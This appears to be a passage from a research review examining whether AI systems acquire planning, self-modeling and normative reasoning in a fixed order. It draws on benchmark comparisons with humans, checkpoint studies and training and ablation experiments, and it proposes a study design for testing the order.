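*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models do much better on simple tasks. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 20 categories, including counting, reading and following directions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

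The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. The best consistency score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

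The drop to 85.8% is less serious than it sounds, because random mistakes alone would produce most of it. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.885). If the model instead failed every task in 3% of the families and was perfect on the rest, its consistency score would be 97%. The top five models also got at least one right answer in every family. Most of their remaining failures therefore look like slips on tasks they can do, not missing capabilities.

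The rule for scoring such slips matters most for weaker models. One such model gave at least one right answer in about 99% of families but was consistently right in only 18.6%. It would pass nearly all the easy tests under a lenient rule and fail most of them under a strict one.

Vision is still the main weakness. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text and symbols. This makes it more likely that some low scores on CoreCognition came from trouble with pictures. But the two benchmarks use different questions, so the high scores on the newer one don't show that current models have mastered perspective taking. Humanity's First Exam also leaves out hard tasks, and its designers chose prompts partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising. It measures how reliable models are on easy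 tasks, but can't show whether those tasks come before harder ones.

### People and models on the same benchmarks

The four-ability index from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab allows a more direct comparison because its data include human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Most people score almost perfectly on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale has to rank the same benchmark as harder for everyone, so it can't fit both groups.

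The September 2026 index, which covered four abilities, placed the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge. It placed them between average people and experts on abstract puzzles, and at about the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks.

This is better evidence than CoreCognition that different things are hard for people and for models, because it compares how hard tasks are for each. But its scientific benchmarks mostly test recall of facts from across a field. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, skilled people working outside their own field scored 22%, experts 81% and the best model 95%. The order might be different for doing research.

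The human data is also limited. Average people mostly took the easy benchmarks, and experts mostly took the hard ones. To compensate, the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, so the index can't reveal a task that average people do better. The four runs that gave different results for some models also placed the human groups differently, especially on agentic tasks.

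Even if the difference is real, it may not last. The index predates GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored high on ARC-AGI-3, so experts may no longer lead on abstract puzzles.

### Using a human order to study models

A human order is most useful as a source of hypotheses. Tomasello's sequence, for example, suggests testing whether AI systems can follow shared norms before they can reconsider their own decisions. Researchers can also adapt well-designed tasks from child psychology, with their control questions and matched formats.

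The order in which children develop capabilities can't show that one capability requires another in an AI system, because an AI system doesn't share a child's biological timetable or early experience. Nearly all children handle objects for a year before they say much, whereas a language model starts with text. That text contains plenty of advice about choosing tools, but may contain much less about how a scene looks from a doll's position across a table.

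Failing an early human test doesn't mean that a model's later abilities are fake. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this mistake as anthropocentric bias, which includes dismissing a capability because a system doesn't achieve it in a recognizably human way. A model that is bad at visual perspective taking may still be good at choosing tools. Applying concept hacking to the tool questions would help show whether it is.

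Comparisons with people are also often unfair because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get only the question. It cites a false-belief test on which models trained only to predict text couldn't answer in the required format, although the probabilities they gave to the possible answers showed competence. If researchers give people more help on the planning tests than they give models, that alone could make the two groups appear to have different orders.

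A good study of the agency hierarchy would give the same tests of planning, self-modeling and normative reasoning to at least three populations: general chatbots, agents trained mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds, and people. The tests should have text versions, so that poor vision isn't mistaken for poor planning, but agents that can't use language would need equivalent tasks in their own environments. Researchers should sort the results within each population before combining them.

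## Testing the order through training and intervention

Testing a model's checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved during training, can show which capabilities it acquired first. Comparing finished systems can show only which capabilities occur together. A few developers publish many checkpoints for each model. Testing all of a model's checkpoints is like testing one child every month instead of comparing children of different ages.

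Researchers can use training checkpoints to test whether a higher capability appears after a lower one, but they can't use them to show that the higher one depends on the lower. To test dependence, they have to change one capability and see what happens to the others.

### The order in which language models learn simple tasks

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acquire skills in a fixed order during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They call this idea the implicit curriculum hypothesis because nobody arranges the text from easy to hard. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", naming a country's capital, or working out whom "she" refers to. Another 38 tasks combine simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both changing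 the verb form and capitalizing it.

They gave these 91 tasks to nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, testing about 20 checkpoints of each. A task "emerges" at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the correlation between two models' orders of emergence averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 across 45 pairs. (The table of correlations adds a tenth model.) Copying emerged first, then many simple operations on letters and words, then logic and simple world knowledge, and then multi-step arithmetic. Amber and Crystal, two models from the same project, had a correlation of 0.87 even though Crystal's training data focused on code and Amber's on ordinary language.

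The evidence that components come before composites is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both, so 29% of cases broke the predicted order. (Liu and colleagues don't explain how 38 composites produce 76 cases.)

The 71% figure may overstate the fit, because a composite that a model never learns counts as emerging at the end and so can't break the order. Twelve of the composites require writing a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on composites of that kind throughout training.

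However, some violations may come from poorly matched tests. All three cases in which a composite scored higher than both its components involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the simple version may have been harder. Models may also be able to use shortcuts. One composite asks for the first letter of a word's Spanish translation, and since "hello" and "hola" both begin with h, a model can get that item right without translating.

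The agreement between models also depends on how one defines emergence. Liu and colleagues tried relative marks, under which a task emerges when a model first reaches a set fraction of its own best score. With fractions of 50% and 80%, the average correlations were only 0.53 and 0.50, and one pair had a correlation of 0.08. They suggest that weak models get credit under relative marks for tasks they can't do, since a model whose best score is 10% reaches 80% of it at a score of 8%. That is a good reason to prefer fixed marks, but fixed marks can inflate the agreement. The tasks that a model never learns all tie for last place, so two models will correlate partly because they fail the same hard tasks.

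Knowing when a model learns the component skills isn't enough to predict when it will combine them. Liu and colleagues predicted how a model's accuracy on each composite task would change during training, using the learning curves of tasks that the model represents in a similar way. Their prediction errors were much larger when they used only the curves of simple tasks than when they also used those of other composite tasks.

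All these tasks are far simpler than planning or normative reasoning, and most have answers of a word or two. Writing "RUNNING" also includes both component skills by construction, whereas nobody has shown that weighing a promise against a duty includes planning. So the study is good evidence that models learn simple skills in a fairly regular order, but it provides almost no evidence about the order of agency capabilities.

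### Does different training data change the order?

If the order comes from the training data, different data should change it. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four copies of a small model (254 million parameters) on about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of educational web text. They first trained three of the copies on about 2.5 billion tokens of symbols: nested brackets for one, procedures such as sorting for another, and formal logical derivations for the third. The fourth copy trained only on the web text.

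The derivations made learning faster. The model that started with derivations needed 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model that saw no symbols to reach an average accuracy of 80% across 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks. The order in which the models learned the tasks changed less, with a correlation of 0.80 between these two models. Across all six pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.90.

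This is only weak evidence that the order holds when the training data changes. Each correlation covers 10 to 15 tasks, so the true value behind the 0.80 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The symbols made up less than 3% of the training data, and all four models then trained on the same text. Cheng and colleagues had the resources for only one full run per condition. Without a second run on identical data, we can't tell whether a correlation of 0.56 reflects the different symbols or just chance.

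A larger change can reverse the order. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on puzzles with two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*. The component tasks are calculating *a*<sup>*x*</sup> and *b*<sup>*x*</sup>, and the composite task is raising *b* to the power *a*<sup>*x*</sup>, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 59. Each training sequence contains examples of both components, followed by examples of the composite. With ten examples of each component and four of the composite, models learned the components first. With four of each component and 16 of the composite, they learned to solve the composite from its own examples before learning the components.

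Lee and colleagues then checked whether the models relied on the components. They showed each model component examples with one pair of hidden numbers and composite examples with another pair. The models trained on few composite examples failed, even after seeing more examples of the composite. The models trained on many composite examples improved slightly as they saw more, so they could partly solve the composite without the components. The same composite task can therefore depend on its components more in one model than in another, which is a problem for any general claim about prerequisites.

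### Why order in time is not dependence

A capability can seem to develop before something it certainly depends on. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict video recorded by cameras worn by young children. They measured how far into training each of four visual capabilities reached 80% of its total gain.

| Capability | Share of training needed |
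|---|---|
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 4.6% |
| Predicting what happens when a hand moves objects | 8.7% |
| Tracking motion from one image to another | 17.4% |
| Separating objects from their surroundings | 69.8% |

The capabilities seem to emerge in stages, with depth first, even though the system needs motion tracking to calculate depth. It does so by applying its motion tracking to a pair of images from two viewpoints. Depth probably reaches its mark earlier because a rough estimate of motion is enough to tell which point is farther away, while the motion test requires an answer within a few pixels. Aw and colleagues warn that the differences partly reflect how hard the benchmarks are and how they are scored.

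The opposite mistake is to assume that whatever came first was necessary for what came later. *SE-GoS* (2026), a paper on skill libraries for AI agents, notes that "order by itself does not separate a prerequisite from a convention".

The order in which skills appear during training can result from the developers' training schedule. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) follows a 30-billion-parameter model through nine checkpoints in five stages of pretraining. Its developers added data resembling records of agents at work only in the third stage. If an agentic skill first appears then, the timing may reflect when they added that data.

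The same caution applies to self-modeling, which seems to develop mostly after pretraining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested when an open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, became able to detect changes that researchers had made to its internal activity. The pretrained model often reported changes that weren't there. Its developers then trained it on example answers, followed by preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The model could detect some real changes with almost no false alarms only after preference training. But when the researchers skipped the example answers and gave the pretrained model preference training directly, it could still tell whether a change had been made, so the earlier stage wasn't necessary.

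*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found slightly different timing for another ability in a related model, OLMo-3-32B. The pretrained model was about as uncertain when predicting its own writing as when predicting other models' writing. It was less uncertain about its own writing in one of three settings after training on example answers, and in all three after preference training. Two abilities that seem to involve self-modeling may therefore emerge at different stages of training.

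Later training may also reveal an ability that a model already had. Lindsey suggests this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, because the post-training method strongly affected how well models did on introspective tasks. A capability that seems to emerge late in training may therefore have been present earlier.

### Training the lower capability first

One kind of intervention trains the lower capability and measures whether the model then learns the higher one faster. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, used this idea to draw skill graphs, with an arrow from skill A to skill B if:

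examples needed to learn B from an even mix of A and B ≤ examples needed to learn B from B alone

About half of the mix is examples of A, so an arrow means that training on A is at least as useful for learning B as training on B itself.

In one experiment, a model had to follow a chain of statements, each of which set a letter equal to the previous one or to its opposite. The model learned the third link in 35.9% fewer training steps when it practiced the first three links together than when it practiced only the third. The earlier links look like prerequisites for the third, but practicing one skill can also speed up learning another that doesn't depend on it. A model learned to find the ones digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it also practiced finding the tens digit, which isn't needed to work out the ones digit. An arrow from one skill to another, if based on such a speedup, therefore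 shows that the first helps a model learn the second, not that it is necessary.

The graph also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4% of the possible arrows when they divided a collection of instructions by type, but only 3.9% when they divided a collection of legal texts by source.

Later skill graphs have their own weaknesses. *CurLL* (2025) used a language model to guess the arrows among skills from different stages of children's development. The guesses included a mistaken arrow from an English skill in stage 2 to a science skill in stage 1.

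*SkillGraph* (2026) gives an agent a library of skills joined by several kinds of links, including prerequisites, and tests the links by deleting them. Deleting the prerequisite links lowered the agent's success rate on simulated household tasks from 93.1% to 87.5%, but deleting every link lowered it only to 89.9%. An online shopping test showed the same pattern. If the agent needed the prerequisite links, deleting every link should have done at least as much harm as deleting those alone. The links also affect which skills the agent looks up, so the experiment doesn't show whether one capability inside a model needs another.

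*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) has better controls. It first trained some models on component skills and others on the composite task, with the same number of examples and reasoning steps. All the models then practiced the composite task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. Those that started with the components did better at every amount of initial training data, and more or harder practice can't explain the difference. The comparison measured how well models learned the composite task, but it doesn't establish whether they could have learned it without the components, despite the word "prerequisite" in the title.

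Planning can limit what a model learns next, at least in mathematics. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable on problems they already knew how to solve, while weak planning limited their progress on less familiar ones. If the hierarchy is right, weak planning should limit normative reasoning in a similar way, but results in mathematics are not evidence about moral or legal norms.

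A lower capability can be a prerequisite for a higher one even if training it doesn't improve the higher one. In *ATOM-Bench* (2026), a model called Pi0.5 controlled two kinds of robot and scored about 80% on single skills, but succeeded at only about 16% of new tasks that combined them. Likewise, even if normative reasoning requires planning, a model might learn to plan and still be bad at normative reasoning because it lacks something else.

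### Training the higher capability directly

A more informative test is to train only the higher capability in a model that lacks both, then check whether the lower one appears. If the model then passes new tests of normative reasoning but still can't plan, normative reasoning doesn't need planning. If planning appears too, that is some evidence for the hierarchy, though both may have improved because the training made the model better at reasoning in general.

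Researchers already train self-modeling directly. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used models with about a billion parameters, which were too small to detect changes to their own internal activity. The researchers altered a model's activity while it read one of ten sentences and trained it to identify that sentence. They then tested it on a task it hadn't practiced, comparing the strength of such changes. A test of the hierarchy should also include an unpracticed task, because success there makes it less likely that the model has learned only a trick for one format. The test would also need to measure planning before and after the training.

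Self-modeling can even seem to appear as a by-product. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), Qwen3-8B learned to respond to each of 500 prompts with a randomly assigned word. It then got better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" without having practiced that question. This is weak evidence of self-modeling, because the model may just have repeated the word it associated with the prompt. A study that trains normative reasoning needs to rule out the same kind of shortcut.

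### Impairing the lower capability

The most direct test of dependence is to take a model that has both capabilities, disable the lower one, and see whether the higher one still works. Researchers could disable planning by training the model to write invalid plans, or by ablation, which means switching off internal parts that matter for planning. Liu and colleagues used causal analysis on one of their models to find the components with the strongest effect on each task, and researchers could use similar methods to choose which parts to switch off.

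The main danger is that damage spreads beyond the targeted skill. Cheng and colleagues removed 40% of the weights from each of their models. Average accuracy fell by 24.7% in the model that had seen no symbols and by 14.4% in the one that had started with derivations. Because the same amount of damage can lower accuracy much more in one model than in another, researchers need a control copy of the same model, with damage aimed at an unrelated skill.

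Here are invented scores for a model before and after such damage:

| | Planning | Normative reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| After impairing planning | 10 | 62 | 66 |
| After impairing translation | 66 | 65 | 66 |

Normative reasoning fell by 18 points when the researchers impaired planning and by 15 points when they impaired translation. Reading fell equally in both copies, so the general damage was about the same, and only three points of the fall in normative reasoning are specific to planning. Since planning almost disappeared, these scores are evidence against normative reasoning depending on it. If the normative score had been 15 after the loss of planning, that would have been good evidence for dependence.

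The model might also still be able to plan but have learned not to show it. To check this, researchers can retrain the model on a few planning problems. If its planning recovers almost at once, the earlier training probably hid the capability instead of removing it.

A little planning ability may also be enough for normative reasoning. Researchers should therefore impair planning by different amounts and look for a point below which normative reasoning collapses. They should then restore planning, without any practice on norms, and see whether normative reasoning returns.

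Self-modeling may be harder to disable because it may involve several mechanisms. In Lindsey's experiments, two introspective behaviors were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the model, while another was most sensitive to changes in an earlier layer. A researcher who impairs only one of these mechanisms could wrongly conclude that normative reasoning works without self-modeling.

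### A design for the three capabilities

A study of the agency hierarchy could use open-weight models from six developers. From each developer, the researchers would choose one model that passes tests of all three capabilities and an earlier or smaller one that fails all three. The passing models would go into the impairment arms and the failing models into the training arms.

| Starting model | Intervention | What to measure |
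|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | Impair planning | Self-modeling and normative reasoning |
| Passes all three | Impair self-modeling | Planning and normative reasoning |
| Passes all three | Impair normative reasoning | Planning and self-modeling |
| Passes all three | Impair translation (control) | All three capabilities |
| Fails all three | Train planning, then self-modeling | How fast it learns self-modeling |
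| Fails all three | Train translation, then self-modeling (control) | The same, and whether planning appears |
| Fails all three | Train planning and self-modeling, then normative reasoning | How fast it learns normative reasoning |
| Fails all three | Train translation, then normative reasoning (control) | The same, and whether planning and self-modeling appear |

Code can score all the training tasks, which keeps the training methods alike:

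- **Planning:** the model solves block-stacking and delivery problems with scrambled names.
- **Self-modeling:** it chooses which short factual questions to answer and which to decline.
- **Normative reasoning:** it decides short cases under invented rules that have a priority order.
- **Translation:** it translates short sentences into an invented language.

Each pair of compared arms should have the same total number of training examples, with answers of similar length. A model that fails every problem can't learn by trial and error, so each kind of training should begin with a few worked examples.

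The final tests should present new items in at least two formats, and these items should include unfamiliar moral dilemmas that don't resemble the invented rules. Reading tests would measure general damage and improvement. The researchers should register a range of fixed pass marks. They should also briefly retrain the impaired models to check for hidden capabilities.

The rival claims predict different results:

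| Claim | Impair planning | Impair self-modeling | Train normative reasoning without the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each higher capability needs the lower ones to work | Both others fail | Normative reasoning fails, planning survives | The model also acquires the other two, or never passes |
| Each needs the lower ones only while the model is learning it | Both others survive | Both others survive | The model also acquires the other two, or never passes |
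| Self-modeling and normative reasoning both need planning, but not each other | Both others fail | Both others survive | The model also acquires planning, or never passes |
| One general ability drives all three | Everything falls, including reading | Everything falls, including reading | Everything improves, including reading |
| The capabilities are unconnected | Both others survive | Both others survive | The model acquires only normative reasoning |

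The first row is the registered hypothesis. It also predicts that impairing normative reasoning will leave planning and self-modeling intact. If planning fails too, either the intervention impaired more than normative reasoning, or planning and normative reasoning depend on each other.

If any of the first three claims is true, a model should learn a higher capability faster after training on the lower ones than after training on translation. As with skill graphs, that result alone wouldn't show that the lower capabilities are prerequisites. The difficulty and acquisition claims don't predict the results of the impairment arms. To test the acquisition claim, researchers need checkpoints from ordinary training, preferably from several runs in which they vary when each kind of data appears.

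With three runs of each arm for each developer, the study would need 144 runs. But runs of the same model aren't independent, so the sample size is closer to six than to 144. If the two kinds of damage had the same effect, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that normative reasoning fell further after the loss of planning than after the control damage in all six models. Even that result wouldn't be enough to support the registered hypothesis, which requires normative reasoning to fail, not just to get somewhat worse.

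The results may also differ across the six models. If four lose normative reasoning along with planning and two keep it on fresh tests, then normative reasoning can work without planning, and the registered hypothesis is false. The four models may depend on planning only because of how they learned, as with Lee and colleagues' puzzles. To skip a planning test, an evaluator would then have to find out which kind of model they had, which would probably take more work than the test.
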